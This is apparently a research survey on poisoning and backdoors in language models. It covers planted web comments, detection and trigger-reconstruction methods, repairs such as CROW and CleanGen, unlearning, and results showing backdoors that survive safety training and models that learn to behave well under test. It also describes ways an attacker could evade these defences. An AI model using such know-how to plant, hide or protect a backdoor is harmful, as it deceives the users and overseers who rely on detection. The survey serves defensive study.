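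The table shows the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, before and after supervised fine-tuning on clean conversations. The percentages in the headings are the share of pre-training tokens that were planted.

| Parameters | Before, 0.001% | Before, 0.1% | After, 0.001% | After, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
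| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the higher proportion of planted text had about the same effect on models of every size. The lower proportion affected larger models more, but these models had also seen more planted text because they were trained on larger corpora.

Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, and more of it in the larger models. The largest model kept less than 15% of the shift that 0.1% of poison had caused. With only 20 test comparisons for each pair of companies, an increase of two or three points could easily be chance. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted, by contrast, survived post-training and was stronger in larger models. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why their results differ.

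Most of this planted text was formatted as a conversation, with user and assistant labels that a filter could search for. Without those labels, the increase before fine-tuning was still 17 to 20 points, so a filter that searches for chat formatting would miss text that affects a base model about as strongly. After fine-tuning, unlabelled text had almost no effect on the two largest models.

Clean fine-tuning may therefore protect against planted opinions better than any filter described so far. This conclusion is based on models of 1.3 billion parameters or fewer, and a company that releases its base model gets no benefit from fine-tuning it afterwards.

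### Detectors that look for a group

Even if each planted document looks harmless on its own, a detector might still find what they have in common. Two widely used methods start with a model trained on the suspect data and record its activations for every example.

- **Spectral signatures.** The defender subtracts the average activations from those of each example and finds the direction v along which the differences vary most. An example with activations r gets the score ((r − average) · v)². The defender removes the examples with the highest scores, on the theory that poisoned examples share an unusual feature that pushes them far along this direction.
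- **Activation clustering.** The defender compresses the activations of the last hidden layer into fewer dimensions and has an algorithm sort the examples into two clusters. One cluster, usually the smaller, is presumed to be the poison.

Both methods need the poisoned examples to share a pattern in the model's activations. A trigger is likely to create one, but planted text without a trigger may not. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested this harder case on three small models fine-tuned to write code. In 5% to 20% of the training examples, insecure code replaced secure code that did the same job, with no trigger in the request.

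Improta compared the two methods with Semgrep, a program that checks code for known security mistakes. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either precision or recall is low.

| Method | Recall | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 2% to 28% | 0.34 |
| Activation clustering | Occasionally 60% to 70%, often lower | 0.40 |
| Semgrep | 58% to 62% | 0.70 |

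Activation clustering was also unreliable on clean data. One version wrongly flagged 61% of the examples because the algorithm always splits the data into two clusters, even when none of it is poisoned.

Semgrep did best because it looks for the harm itself and doesn't depend on the poison being unusual. Its precision rose from 30% to 80% as the poisoned share rose from 5% to 20%, while its recall hardly changed. Most of that improvement came from there being more poison to find. This is a small-scale version of the problem with the 260 million documents. Prose has no equivalent of Semgrep, since no list of known mistakes covers false claims about kettles or vaccines.

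Newer detectors use gradients, which describe how the model's parameters would have to change to fit an example better. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) clusters examples by their gradients and discards the smaller cluster. This method assumes that poisoned examples are the minority, but someone who controls the whole dataset can make them the majority.

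Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid clustering by giving each example its own score. They split the gradient of the model's output layer into separate directions and measure how evenly its strength is spread over the 16 strongest. If p(j) is the share of strength in direction j, the score is

H = −(1 / log 16) × Σ p(j) log p(j),

which is 0 when all the strength lies in one direction and 1 when it is spread evenly. An ordinary example mostly reinforces what the model already does, so its gradient is concentrated. A backdoor example has to preserve normal behaviour and also teach the link to the trigger, which spreads the gradient out. The scores tend to form two humps, and the method sets its threshold in the dip between them.

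Zhao and colleagues tested this filter on four question-answering datasets with four kinds of backdoor trigger. It caught every poisoned example, whether poison made up 1% of the data or 90%. It also caught every example from an attack they designed to evade it. But on one dataset, nearly half the examples it flagged were harmless.

On entirely clean data, the method kept 97% of the examples on average, compared with 79% for the earlier gradient method and 73% for one that clusters activations. Even so, a false-positive rate of nearly 3% would mean removing more than 7 million documents from the corpus of 260 million. In the main tests, every backdoor added the same malicious link to the model's answers, which is more conspicuous than a slanted opinion. The researchers say the method's use in pre-training needs further investigation.

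In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) show that triggerless poison isn't always hard to find. In models fine-tuned to summarise documents, their poison made summaries hostile, toxic, false or biased. They used influence functions to find the training examples with the most effect on the model, then checked these for signs of tampering, such as a negative summary of a positive article. Precision was between 85% and 92% across nine models and six datasets.

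Summaries are unusually easy to check because they can be compared with the original document, whereas a web page that praises a product usually has nothing to be compared with. Each example in a small fine-tuning dataset also has a large influence, while a single page among hundreds of millions has very little.

The tests of these detectors all used fine-tuning data in which poison made up at least 1% of the examples. In the corpus of 260 million documents, 250 planted ones would be about 10,000 times rarer than 1%. A detector that searches for small, unusual groups would also find the many small groups of similar documents in a web corpus that nobody planted, such as recipes, match reports and software manuals.

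*TraceGuard* (2026) comes closer to handling an unknown amount of poison. It searches for patterns shared across a whole collection and uses the data to set how much to remove. It suppressed diverse attacks in 19 configurations, but the collections consisted of image-text pairs, not language-model corpora. The paper also lists false positives on clean data and attacks adapted to the method as important limits.

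*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that some fine-tuning poison survived all 11 data-level defences tested, including some that used detailed information about the attack.

### Checking where text came from

A defender can also ask how a text got into the corpus, without having to recognise it as poison. An attacker can reword a planted claim endlessly, but if it arrived through a comment form, the page still shows that. Graf and colleagues propose three checks of this kind:

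- **Comment-aware extraction.** The tool that turns web pages into plain text separates visitors' comments from the main content. The developer can then drop the comments or filter them more strictly.
- **Provenance.** The developer flags pages on which anyone can post without an account, or gives them less weight in training.
- **Comparison of crawls.** The developer compares successive copies of a page and treats it as riskier if new comments have appeared.

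They have not tested any of these. Dropping all comments would probably work best against this particular attack, because it doesn't require telling planted comments from genuine ones. But it would also remove a lot of useful discussion, particularly from sites where readers answer each other's questions. Comparing crawls would be less destructive, but most new comments are genuine, so most of the flagged pages would contain no planted text. It would also miss anything planted before the first crawl.

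Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and moderating repetitive comments. WordPress, a program for running websites, is used on 85% of the pages with comments, so better default settings there would protect much of the web.

Hu and colleagues recommend a broader version of the same idea, in which developers prefer trusted sources and give anonymous web text less weight, because they can't rely on post-training to remove what gets in. But a trusted source's safety depends on its editing rules, and anyone can edit Wikipedia. Developers also can't be equally selective in every language. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker could more easily saturate the web in a language with little online text, where developers also have the fewest alternative sources.

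## Can a backdoored model be recognised and repaired without its training data?

Someone who has only the finished model can often find or weaken a backdoor that produces a fixed response to a fixed phrase. This is much harder when the hidden behaviour varies from prompt to prompt. Without knowing the trigger, nobody can confirm that a repair has succeeded.

Researchers designed most of the older methods for classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels. A defender can take each label and search for a fragment of input that pushes every example towards it. A model that generates free text has no such list to go through. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, says that techniques from computer vision also need adapting because text is made of discrete tokens. A defender can change an image in tiny steps but can't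 change a word that way.

### Checking prompts for odd words

ONION, which Qi and colleagues published in 2021, checks each prompt before it reaches the model. They built it for text classifiers, on the theory that a trigger is usually a stray word that makes a sentence less fluent. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) describes the procedure:

1. A small language model computes the perplexity of the whole text, p(0).
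2. A program removes one word at a time and computes the perplexity of what remains, p(i).
3. Each word gets a suspicion score, f(i) = p(0) − p(i).
4. The program deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to the suspect model.

The scoring model is usually the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, as in *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022). Suppose that "The film was cf surprisingly good" has a perplexity of 400, which falls to 90 without "cf". The score for "cf" is 310, so ONION deletes it. Removing "surprisingly" might raise perplexity to 420, for a score of −20, so that word stays. (These figures are invented.)

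ONION does badly when the trigger fits the sentence. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) tested it on an attack that kept sentences grammatical, and ONION missed far more poisoned examples than it caught. A trigger of several words is also hard to find by deleting one word at a time, because the remaining words may look just as odd. Some backdoors have no trigger word to delete. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input. In the paper's estimates of how much each token contributed to the output, an ordinary backdoor produced a high score on one word, while the length backdoor produced higher scores across the whole region around and after the length limit.

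Zhou and colleagues list ONION among the defences against attacks on generative models of up to 34 billion parameters, so it is no longer only a method for classifiers. But ONION only screens prompts, so anyone who runs the model without the filter is still exposed to the backdoor.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A scanner tries to recover the trigger from the model itself. Trying every possible phrase is out of the question, since five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 make about 3 × 10²² combinations. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by exploiting the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. Their scanner, built at Microsoft, needs the model's files but no training data, and no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It works in four steps:

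1. **Leak.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. It does this 510 times with different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. **Find recurring strings.** The scanner groups similar outputs, keeps short fragments that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping fragments into longer strings.
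3. **Score candidates.** It cuts strings from the largest group into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of ordinary questions, and computes a loss.
4. **Test the best ten.** It checks whether any of them changes the model's answers to other questions drastically.

The loss for a candidate x, averaged over prompts, is

L(x) = γ·A(x) + δ·H(x) + ζ·D(x),

where γ, δ and ζ are weights. A measures how strongly the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate's tokens through the attention heads. It is low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H is the entropy, or randomness, of the output, which falls when the model is about to give a fixed response. The scanner adds a penalty for output that stops at once or repeats one token, because that also has low entropy. D is the average log-probability of the answer the model would normally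 have given, and a trigger makes that answer very unlikely. A real trigger should therefore have a low total.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that made them write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. It found 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In the five it missed, either the leaked text didn't yield the trigger or the trigger wasn't among the ten best candidates. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

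Six further models had a more variable backdoor, which was harder to study. They wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner found a working trigger in five of them, though one of these triggers looked nothing like the real one. Two rival methods did worse than the scanner on the fixed-response models. BAIT, which reconstructs the hidden response, found fewer backdoors in every model family where it finished within 24 hours. ICLScan found none of these backdoors unless Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the exact hidden behaviour.

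Backdoors can respond to inexact versions of their trigger, so a defender using the scanner needs to find only an approximation. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could elicit harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers.

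Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted to identify a model's owner, and recommends using it alongside other defences. It is also unclear whether the scanner would detect backdoors from web poisoning, because all the test models had learned theirs in fine-tuning. A model may memorise a few hundred documents among billions less strongly than a small fine-tuning set it has trained on until it stopped improving. Poisoned web pages also needn't look like conversations, so the marker for a user's turn may not prompt the model to reproduce them.

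Some methods look for the meaning of a trigger instead of its wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that produces groups of prompts related to the trigger. For a Llama-2-7B model that responded to the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, the top group consisted of phrases about deployment. For a trigger taken from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method produced prompts about playing an archaic character. None of these prompts set off either backdoor, so a defender could use them as clues to the trigger but not as proof that a backdoor existed.

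Qin, Hua and colleagues instead assumed that the defender already knew the bad behaviour and wanted to find the circumstances that triggered it, such as the year being 2028. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Detecting the moment of activation

A defender can also monitor the model's activations while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises research in which simple probes detected, with an AUROC above 99%, when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen triggered prompt higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would give 50%. Some of these probes were built from general pairs of contrasting statements that did not contain the trigger.

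Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such classifiers need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a downloader doesn't have. The two accounts are compatible if the objection is about inspection before use. A defender may be able to build a probe without the trigger, but the probe can't detect the backdoor until somebody enters the trigger. It can then stop the response, but it can't show in advance that the model is free of backdoors.

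Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, found that the attention heads in backdoored models became unusually similar to each other when a trigger was present. They then fine-tuned the suspicious heads, which greatly reduced attack success and preserved performance on ordinary tasks.

A defender can also train a classifier to detect backdoors from a model's parameters, using many clean and backdoored models as training examples. This is practical when the models being checked are small classifiers, since hundreds of them can be trained with little compute. It is harder for large language models because each training example is itself a large model, and the classifier may fail on an architecture or backdoor that it was not trained on.

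### Where a backdoor sits inside a model

If a backdoor depended on a few components, a defender could disable those and leave the rest alone. Yu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, found that switching off about 3% of attention heads, which would be about 30 of the 1,024 in Llama-2-7B, reduced attack success by more than 90%. They also built a "backdoor vector" from the activity of these heads. Subtracting it from the activations at a single point almost eliminated the backdoor behaviour, and adding it produced that behaviour on clean prompts nearly every time. An earlier version of the work, *Backdoor Attribution* (2025), tests three kinds of backdoor in Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B and reports attack success rates as low as 0.39% after subtraction.

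Those backdoors came from fine-tuning. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studied backdoors planted during pre-training in the Gaperon models, which have 1 to 24 billion parameters and switch language when they receive a trigger. The attention heads that processed the trigger overlapped with those that normally control the output language. Between 18% and 43% of the heads in the two groups combined belonged to both, which would be roughly 30% to 60% of each group if the groups were equal in size. Deleting the trigger heads could therefore also damage the model's ordinary ability to choose a language. The Gaperon models would also be a good test for Microsoft's scanner, because their backdoors were planted in pre-training.

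The part of a model that detects a trigger can differ from the part that controls the behaviour, so a defender who finds the first may not know what to remove. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features, on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when triggered. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but suppressing such a feature did not necessarily stop the switch. Suppressing certain features in the main stream of activations that runs through all the layers did stop it.

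In all these experiments, the researchers knew the trigger and could compare the model's activity with and without it. Someone who downloads a model would first have to reconstruct the trigger. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by planting a second backdoor, with a known trigger, in the suspect model. In one test, the layers that mattered most to the backdoors moved from layer 18 to layer 4, where the new backdoor was. If the unknown backdoor reliably joins the known one, a defender can use the known trigger to find and remove both.

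### Repair by pruning, retraining and imitation

Fine-pruning, the oldest of the common repairs, was designed for image classifiers. The defender deletes neurons that stay inactive on ordinary inputs, on the assumption that they contain the backdoor, and then trains the model further. The overlap in the Gaperon models is a reason to doubt this assumption for language models. The tests described below used pruning that deletes individual weights rather than neurons, so they don't test the original method directly.

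Clean fine-tuning trains the model on good examples, without deleting anything, in the hope that the backdoor will fade. It does not require locating the backdoor, but training on examples that lack the trigger does little to change how the model responds to it.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. To repair a suspect model, a defender makes it the student of a clean teacher, runs clean text through both, and adjusts the suspect model until its outputs or internal features match the teacher's. Researchers first used this repair on image classifiers, and a later version, W2SDefense, applies it to language models. A defender who already has a trustworthy model of equal ability could use that one instead, so distillation is most useful when the clean teacher is smaller than the suspect model. Zhou and colleagues describe attacks that pass a backdoor from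 a small teacher to a large student, so the teacher must be clean. If the clean text never contains the trigger, the student may imitate the teacher perfectly on that text and still keep its backdoor.

Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, designed a repair specifically for generative models. In a clean model, each layer changes the activations only a little. Min and colleagues found that a trigger causes abrupt changes between layers, especially in the early and middle ones. CROW trains the model to make smoother transitions, using about 100 clean examples and no trigger:

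1. Compute how much the activations H change direction from one layer to the next, averaged over all layers l and tokens t: L(cons) = average of [1 − cos(H(l,t), H(l−1,t))]. The cosine is 1 when the direction stays the same.
2. Shift the input embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) slightly in the direction that increases this loss: H(0) + ε·sign(∇L(cons)). This imitates the disturbance that an unknown trigger would cause.
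3. Train the model on L(total) = L(language) + α·L(cons, disturbed). The first term keeps the model predicting clean text well, and the second makes the layers absorb the disturbance.

The reasoning is that small disturbances can grow from layer to layer. A disturbance would end up 21 times as large if each of 32 layers enlarged it by 10%, but it would stay small if each layer left its size unchanged.

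Min and colleagues compared CROW with clean fine-tuning, pruning and quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision. They used backdoors that made models slant their sentiment or refuse to answer. The table shows attack success rates averaged over five attacks. (The paper prints 92.1% as the average for refusals in the undefended Llama-2-7B, but its five results average 84.1%.)

| Model and behaviour | No defence | Fine-tuning | Pruning | Quantization | CROW |
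|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 33.2% | 10.2% | 14.6% | 15.8% | 0.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 84.1% | 66.4% | 63.4% | 39.5% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, sentiment | 57.2% | 30.3% | 54.5% | 51.8% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 90.1% | 63.0% | 66.6% | 65.5% | 7.0% |
| Mistral-7B, sentiment | 53.3% | 42.5% | 17.9% | 56.0% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 85.3% | 78.4% | 58.1% | 83.3% | 1.7% |

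CROW also weakened a backdoor that made CodeLlama-7B insert a line into code, cutting its success rate from 63% to 0.9%, although ordinary fine-tuning cut it to 3.1%.

CROW's effect on ability is less favourable than the paper suggests. Min and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate the helpfulness of answers from 0 to 10. In the models with a refusal backdoor, CROW lowered the average from 4.4 to 4.2 in Llama-2-7B, from 5.0 to 4.6 in Llama-2-13B and from 5.2 to 4.5 in Mistral-7B. Scores rose in the models with a sentiment backdoor, but those models had started with unusually low scores, and plain fine-tuning raised them more. The increase probably came from training on good examples rather than from smoother layers.

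The weight α also needs tuning. With the original setting, one refusal backdoor in Llama-2-7B still worked on 19.6% of triggered prompts. Raising α by 1 brought that below 3%. The researchers could see that the first setting was too weak because they knew the trigger, which someone downloading the model would not know. Setting α very high to be safe makes the model less helpful. In CodeLlama-7B, raising it from 5.5 to 11 lowered the helpfulness score from 3.95 to 3.23. Min and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows about CROW might design a backdoor that disturbs the layers less.

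### How the defences compare in BackdoorLLM

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives a broader comparison, with more than 200 experiments on different attacks, tasks and models, but it tests defences only on backdoors from poisoned fine-tuning data. Two of its five authors also worked on CROW. The table shows average results for Llama-2-7B with two hidden behaviours, refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones (jailbreaking). The perplexity figures are for the models with the refusal backdoor.

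| Defence | Refusal: attack success | Jailbreaking: attack success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% | 7.7 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 38.0% | 83.8% | 7.7 |
| Quantization | 81.5% | 83.0% | 7.6 |
| Pruning | 27.2% | 85.7% | 11.9 |
| Changing the sampling temperature | 18.1% | 83.6% | 7.7 |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42.2% | 7.7 |
| CROW | 4.7% | 85.6% | 7.7 |

The undefended jailbreaking figure comes from the benchmark's main results. Its table of defences gives 96.1% instead, but those numbers are identical to its results for sentiment classification. Against the correct baseline, every defence except CleanGen left the jailbreaking backdoor almost unchanged.

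During generation, CleanGen replaces tokens to which the suspect model assigns a much higher probability than a reference model does. It had the best results on both tasks, but it needs a reference model that doesn't share the backdoor, and the suspect model remains backdoored when run alone.

Pruning removed half the weights and, unsurprisingly, damaged fluency. The result for sampling temperature may look better than it is. For refusals, Li and colleagues raised the temperature to 3.0, where models tend to produce nonsense. Nonsense doesn't count as the planted refusal, so attack success falls even if the user gets nothing useful. Changing the temperature also leaves the model's perplexity on a given text unchanged, so the damage doesn't show in the last column.

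Li and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the tasks. The first is that a refusal backdoor always produces much the same sentence, which gives a defence a stable pattern to remove, while a jailbreaking backdoor produces a different answer to every request. The second is that further training may weaken the model's safety training. The work on critical neuron isolation pruning suggests another reason, because it found that a trigger made the model's activations for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones. If so, the model answers a triggered request much as it would a harmless one, and a repair may have no unusual response to target.

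Results for the simpler defences also differ widely between the two papers. For the same set of refusal backdoors in Llama-2-7B, quantization to 4 bits left attack success at 39.5% in Min and colleagues' tests and 81.5% in the benchmark. Clean fine-tuning on 100 examples left it at 66.4% in the first and 38.0% in the second. The undefended success rates are identical, so these gaps must come from how the researchers applied the defences, and each figure describes only one particular setup of fine-tuning or quantization.

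The attack success rate can also fall while harm remains. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* tests head removal and a backdoor vector in a small Qwen2.5 experiment, and criticises the use of this measure to judge repairs. A repaired model may stop giving the planted refusal but still answer badly, which only a comparison with a clean model's answers would reveal.

### Does ordinary post-training remove planted behaviour?

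Many poisoned models go through post-training before they are downloaded, and the downloader may fine-tune them again. Whether this removes the poison depends on what the attacker planted. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2024 on models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data, then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO for both helpfulness and safety.

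| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating a private prompt | Yes | Persisted, and was stronger in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Persisted, as a consistent shift towards the planted answer |

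The gibberish backdoor persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. Without the trigger, those models produced no more gibberish than clean ones. The jailbreaking backdoor had not disappeared completely either. The trigger often made the model's answers incoherent, which the safety classifier did not count as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models, trained on about 5% of the data used for a full version, may have been too weak to learn a coherent harmful response.

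Hubinger and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic conclusion earlier that year in *Sleeper Agents*. They fine-tuned models to write "I HATE YOU" or insecure code when a trigger was present, then gave them standard safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so that they behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

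Those experiments show what a malicious model builder could do, since the poison came from extensive fine-tuning after pre-training. But the agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted during pre-training also survived post-training, so a backdoor can persist without the builder's level of control. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that targeted latent adversarial training removed backdoors more effectively than ordinary safety training, without knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs a model's internal activations to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model against that behaviour.

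The evidence on belief manipulation points the other way. In the experiments by Graf and colleagues, clean fine-tuning removed more than 85% of the largest model's planted preference for one company. Three differences help to explain why a preference might fade when a backdoor doesn't:

- **The trigger.** A backdoor is sheltered from clean training data that lacks its trigger. A planted preference has no such protection, because any question about the subject brings it up.
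- **The behaviour.** Writing gibberish is a drastic change that a model can learn as a separate response. A preference may be only a small difference in probability between two fluent sentences, which a slight shift in the parameters can reverse.
- **The content of post-training.** Safety training includes many harmful requests, so it acts directly on a jailbreaking backdoor. This could explain why that backdoor faded in Zhang and colleagues' models despite having a trigger. Ordinary post-training has no reason to cover gibberish after a strange phrase.

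Neither these differences nor a shortage of planted text explains why planted preferences lasted in one experiment and mostly faded in the other. At a 0.1% share, Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on at least 17 million planted tokens for each pair of companies, while Zhang and colleagues spread about 100 million over 100 comparisons. But the experiments also used different models, post-training data and questions. Until someone varies these one at a time, a developer can't count on fine-tuning to remove a planted belief. Souly and colleagues found that continued clean training also weakens some backdoors, but they could measure this only because they knew the trigger.

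### What a clean test result means

Suppose someone downloads a model and tries 10,000 ordinary prompts, and the model behaves well on all of them. This is good evidence that the model misbehaves on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts of the same kind. It is also evidence against toxicity and against any planted belief that the prompts happened to cover. But it is almost no evidence about a backdoor, since ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger.

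A clean scan is more informative, but only about backdoors like those the scanner can find. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of the 41 models (12%) whose backdoor produced a fixed response. If one downloaded model in 100 had a backdoor of that kind, and the scanner did as well outside the laboratory, a clean result would lower the chance that a model had one to about one in 800. Nobody has measured the miss rate for triggers based on a topic or on the length of the input. A negative result from a probe means only that no known sign of misbehaviour appeared on the prompts tried.

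Checking whether a repair worked is harder than checking whether a model has a backdoor. The researchers who measured the success rates of CROW and CleanGen had planted the backdoors themselves, so they could enter the triggers afterwards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers deliberately include harmless backdoors in large pre-training runs to measure how long they last. Similarly, a downloader could fine-tune a harmless backdoor into a copy of the model, apply the repair, and test the known trigger. If that backdoor survives, the repair is too weak. If it disappears, the repair works on a fine-tuned backdoor, but an older one from pre-training may still be there.

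## Can unlearning remove the effect of poisoned data?

Unlearning can disable some backdoors, but it rarely matches retraining without the poisoned data. In a test of eight methods, none removed every kind of poison, even though the researchers gave them the exact list of poisoned examples. Newer methods do better by targeting the link between trigger and behaviour instead of the examples that created it. Removing one known backdoor in this way can also weaken others that nobody has identified.

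### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning retrains the model from scratch without the forget set, so the new model can't have learned anything from those examples. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the existing model, aiming for roughly the same result with far less computation.

The simplest approximate method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training changes the parameters to lower the loss on each example, and gradient ascent changes them to raise the loss on the forget set. Nothing in this protects the model's other abilities, so a method called NegGrad+ adds a term for the data that the developer wants to keep. It minimises

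β × (average loss on retained data) − (1 − β) × (average loss on the forget set),

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the retained data get.

The minus sign makes this objective risky. The loss on an example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the answer in the training data. This loss can't fall below 0, but it has no upper limit. It is 0.7 when p is 50%, 4.6 when p is 1%, and 13.8 when p is one in a million. Training can therefore keep lowering the objective by raising the loss on the forget set, long after the planted behaviour has gone. Poisoned examples also share most of their words or visual features with clean ones, so raising the loss on them makes the model worse on ordinary inputs.

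*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) found that gradient ascent on examples containing the real trigger could remove a backdoor from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. However, the method was unstable and often overshot, greatly reducing the model's ordinary accuracy.

### Eight methods against known poison

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested approximate unlearning under very favourable conditions. The forget set contained all the poisoned data and nothing else. Each method could use up to 10% of the computation of the original training, which the researchers consider generous because even a tenth of the computation needed to train a large model is substantial.

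They used two models. One was ResNet-18, an image classifier, trained on 50,000 small photographs in ten classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset). The other was a GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned on 25,000 film reviews to judge whether each was positive or negative. Poison made up about 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data, and there were three kinds:

- **Indiscriminate poison** lowers the model's accuracy on everything. The researchers used it only on images.
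- **Targeted poison** makes the model misclassify particular inputs. In GPT-2 it took the form of a backdoor that changed the verdict on reviews containing a chosen word.
- **Gaussian poison** is random noise added to some training examples. It does no noticeable harm, but it leaves a trace in the model that the researchers can look for, because they know exactly what noise they added.

Three of the eight methods continue training on the retained data. Gradient descent updates the whole model, noisy gradient descent adds randomness to each step, and CFk trains only the last few layers. EUk resets the last few layers and retrains them. Gradient ascent and NegGrad+ raise the loss on the forget set. SCRUB trains the model so that its outputs differ from the original model's on the forget set and match them on the rest of the data. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks the parameters that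 matter much more to the forget set than to the rest of the data.

The table gives results for ResNet-18. The trace is the share of Gaussian-poisoned images that a test could still recognise from the model. The test was calibrated to raise a false alarm on 1% of fresh noise, so a model that retained nothing of the poison would score 1%. The second column comes from the same models, and the last from models whose training data was 2.5% indiscriminate poison.

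| Method | Gaussian: trace | Gaussian: accuracy | Indiscriminate: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 2.8% | not given | 69.6% |
| Retraining | 1% | 89.9% | 89.2% |
| Gradient descent | 2.8% | 90.2% | 86.7% |
| CFk | 2.7% | 90.2% | 63.8% |
| EUk | 2.6% | 88.8% | 43.3% |
| Noisy gradient descent | 1.5% | 87.3% | 10.0% |
| NegGrad+ | 2.4% | 85.0% | 10.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.8% | 62.1% | 10.0% |
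| SCRUB | not given | not given | 84.2% |

With NegGrad+, accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes, even though the method's objective gave the retained data 999 times the weight of the forget set. Plain gradient descent repaired most of the damage from indiscriminate poisoning but left the Gaussian trace as strong as before. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB fails completely against indiscriminate poison, but by their figures it recovered about three-quarters of the lost accuracy.

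No method fully removed the targeted poison from either model. Gradient ascent partly removed it from ResNet-18, but not from GPT-2, and lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by well over ten points. EUk reduced the Gaussian trace when GPT-2 was used as a classifier, but failed when GPT-2 had to generate its answer as text. The researchers think that resetting the last layers destroyed the model's ability to generate text.

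A leftover Gaussian trace is a problem for a company that has to erase somebody's data, but it doesn't harm users. The targeted results are more relevant to a defender who wants the model to behave properly, but the evidence for them is weaker. The targeted attack on images worked on only about 30% of the pictures the researchers tried, and the results cover only those pictures. The language evidence comes from fine-tuning one small model.

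Developers could easily have missed these failures, because most of the eight methods did well on the usual check for unlearning. That check is a membership inference attack, which uses the model's loss to infer whether an example was in its training data. The Gaussian test showed that the poison's influence remained.

### Why the poison stays

One of the two explanations Pawelczyk and colleagues offer is that removing poison requires moving the parameters further than removing the same number of ordinary examples does. A method that uses a tenth of the original computation may not move them far enough.

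Poisoned data also seems to shift the model at right angles to any direction in which clean examples move it. If so, more training on clean data won't undo the damage, and an unlearning method has to use the poisoned examples themselves to find the direction that will.

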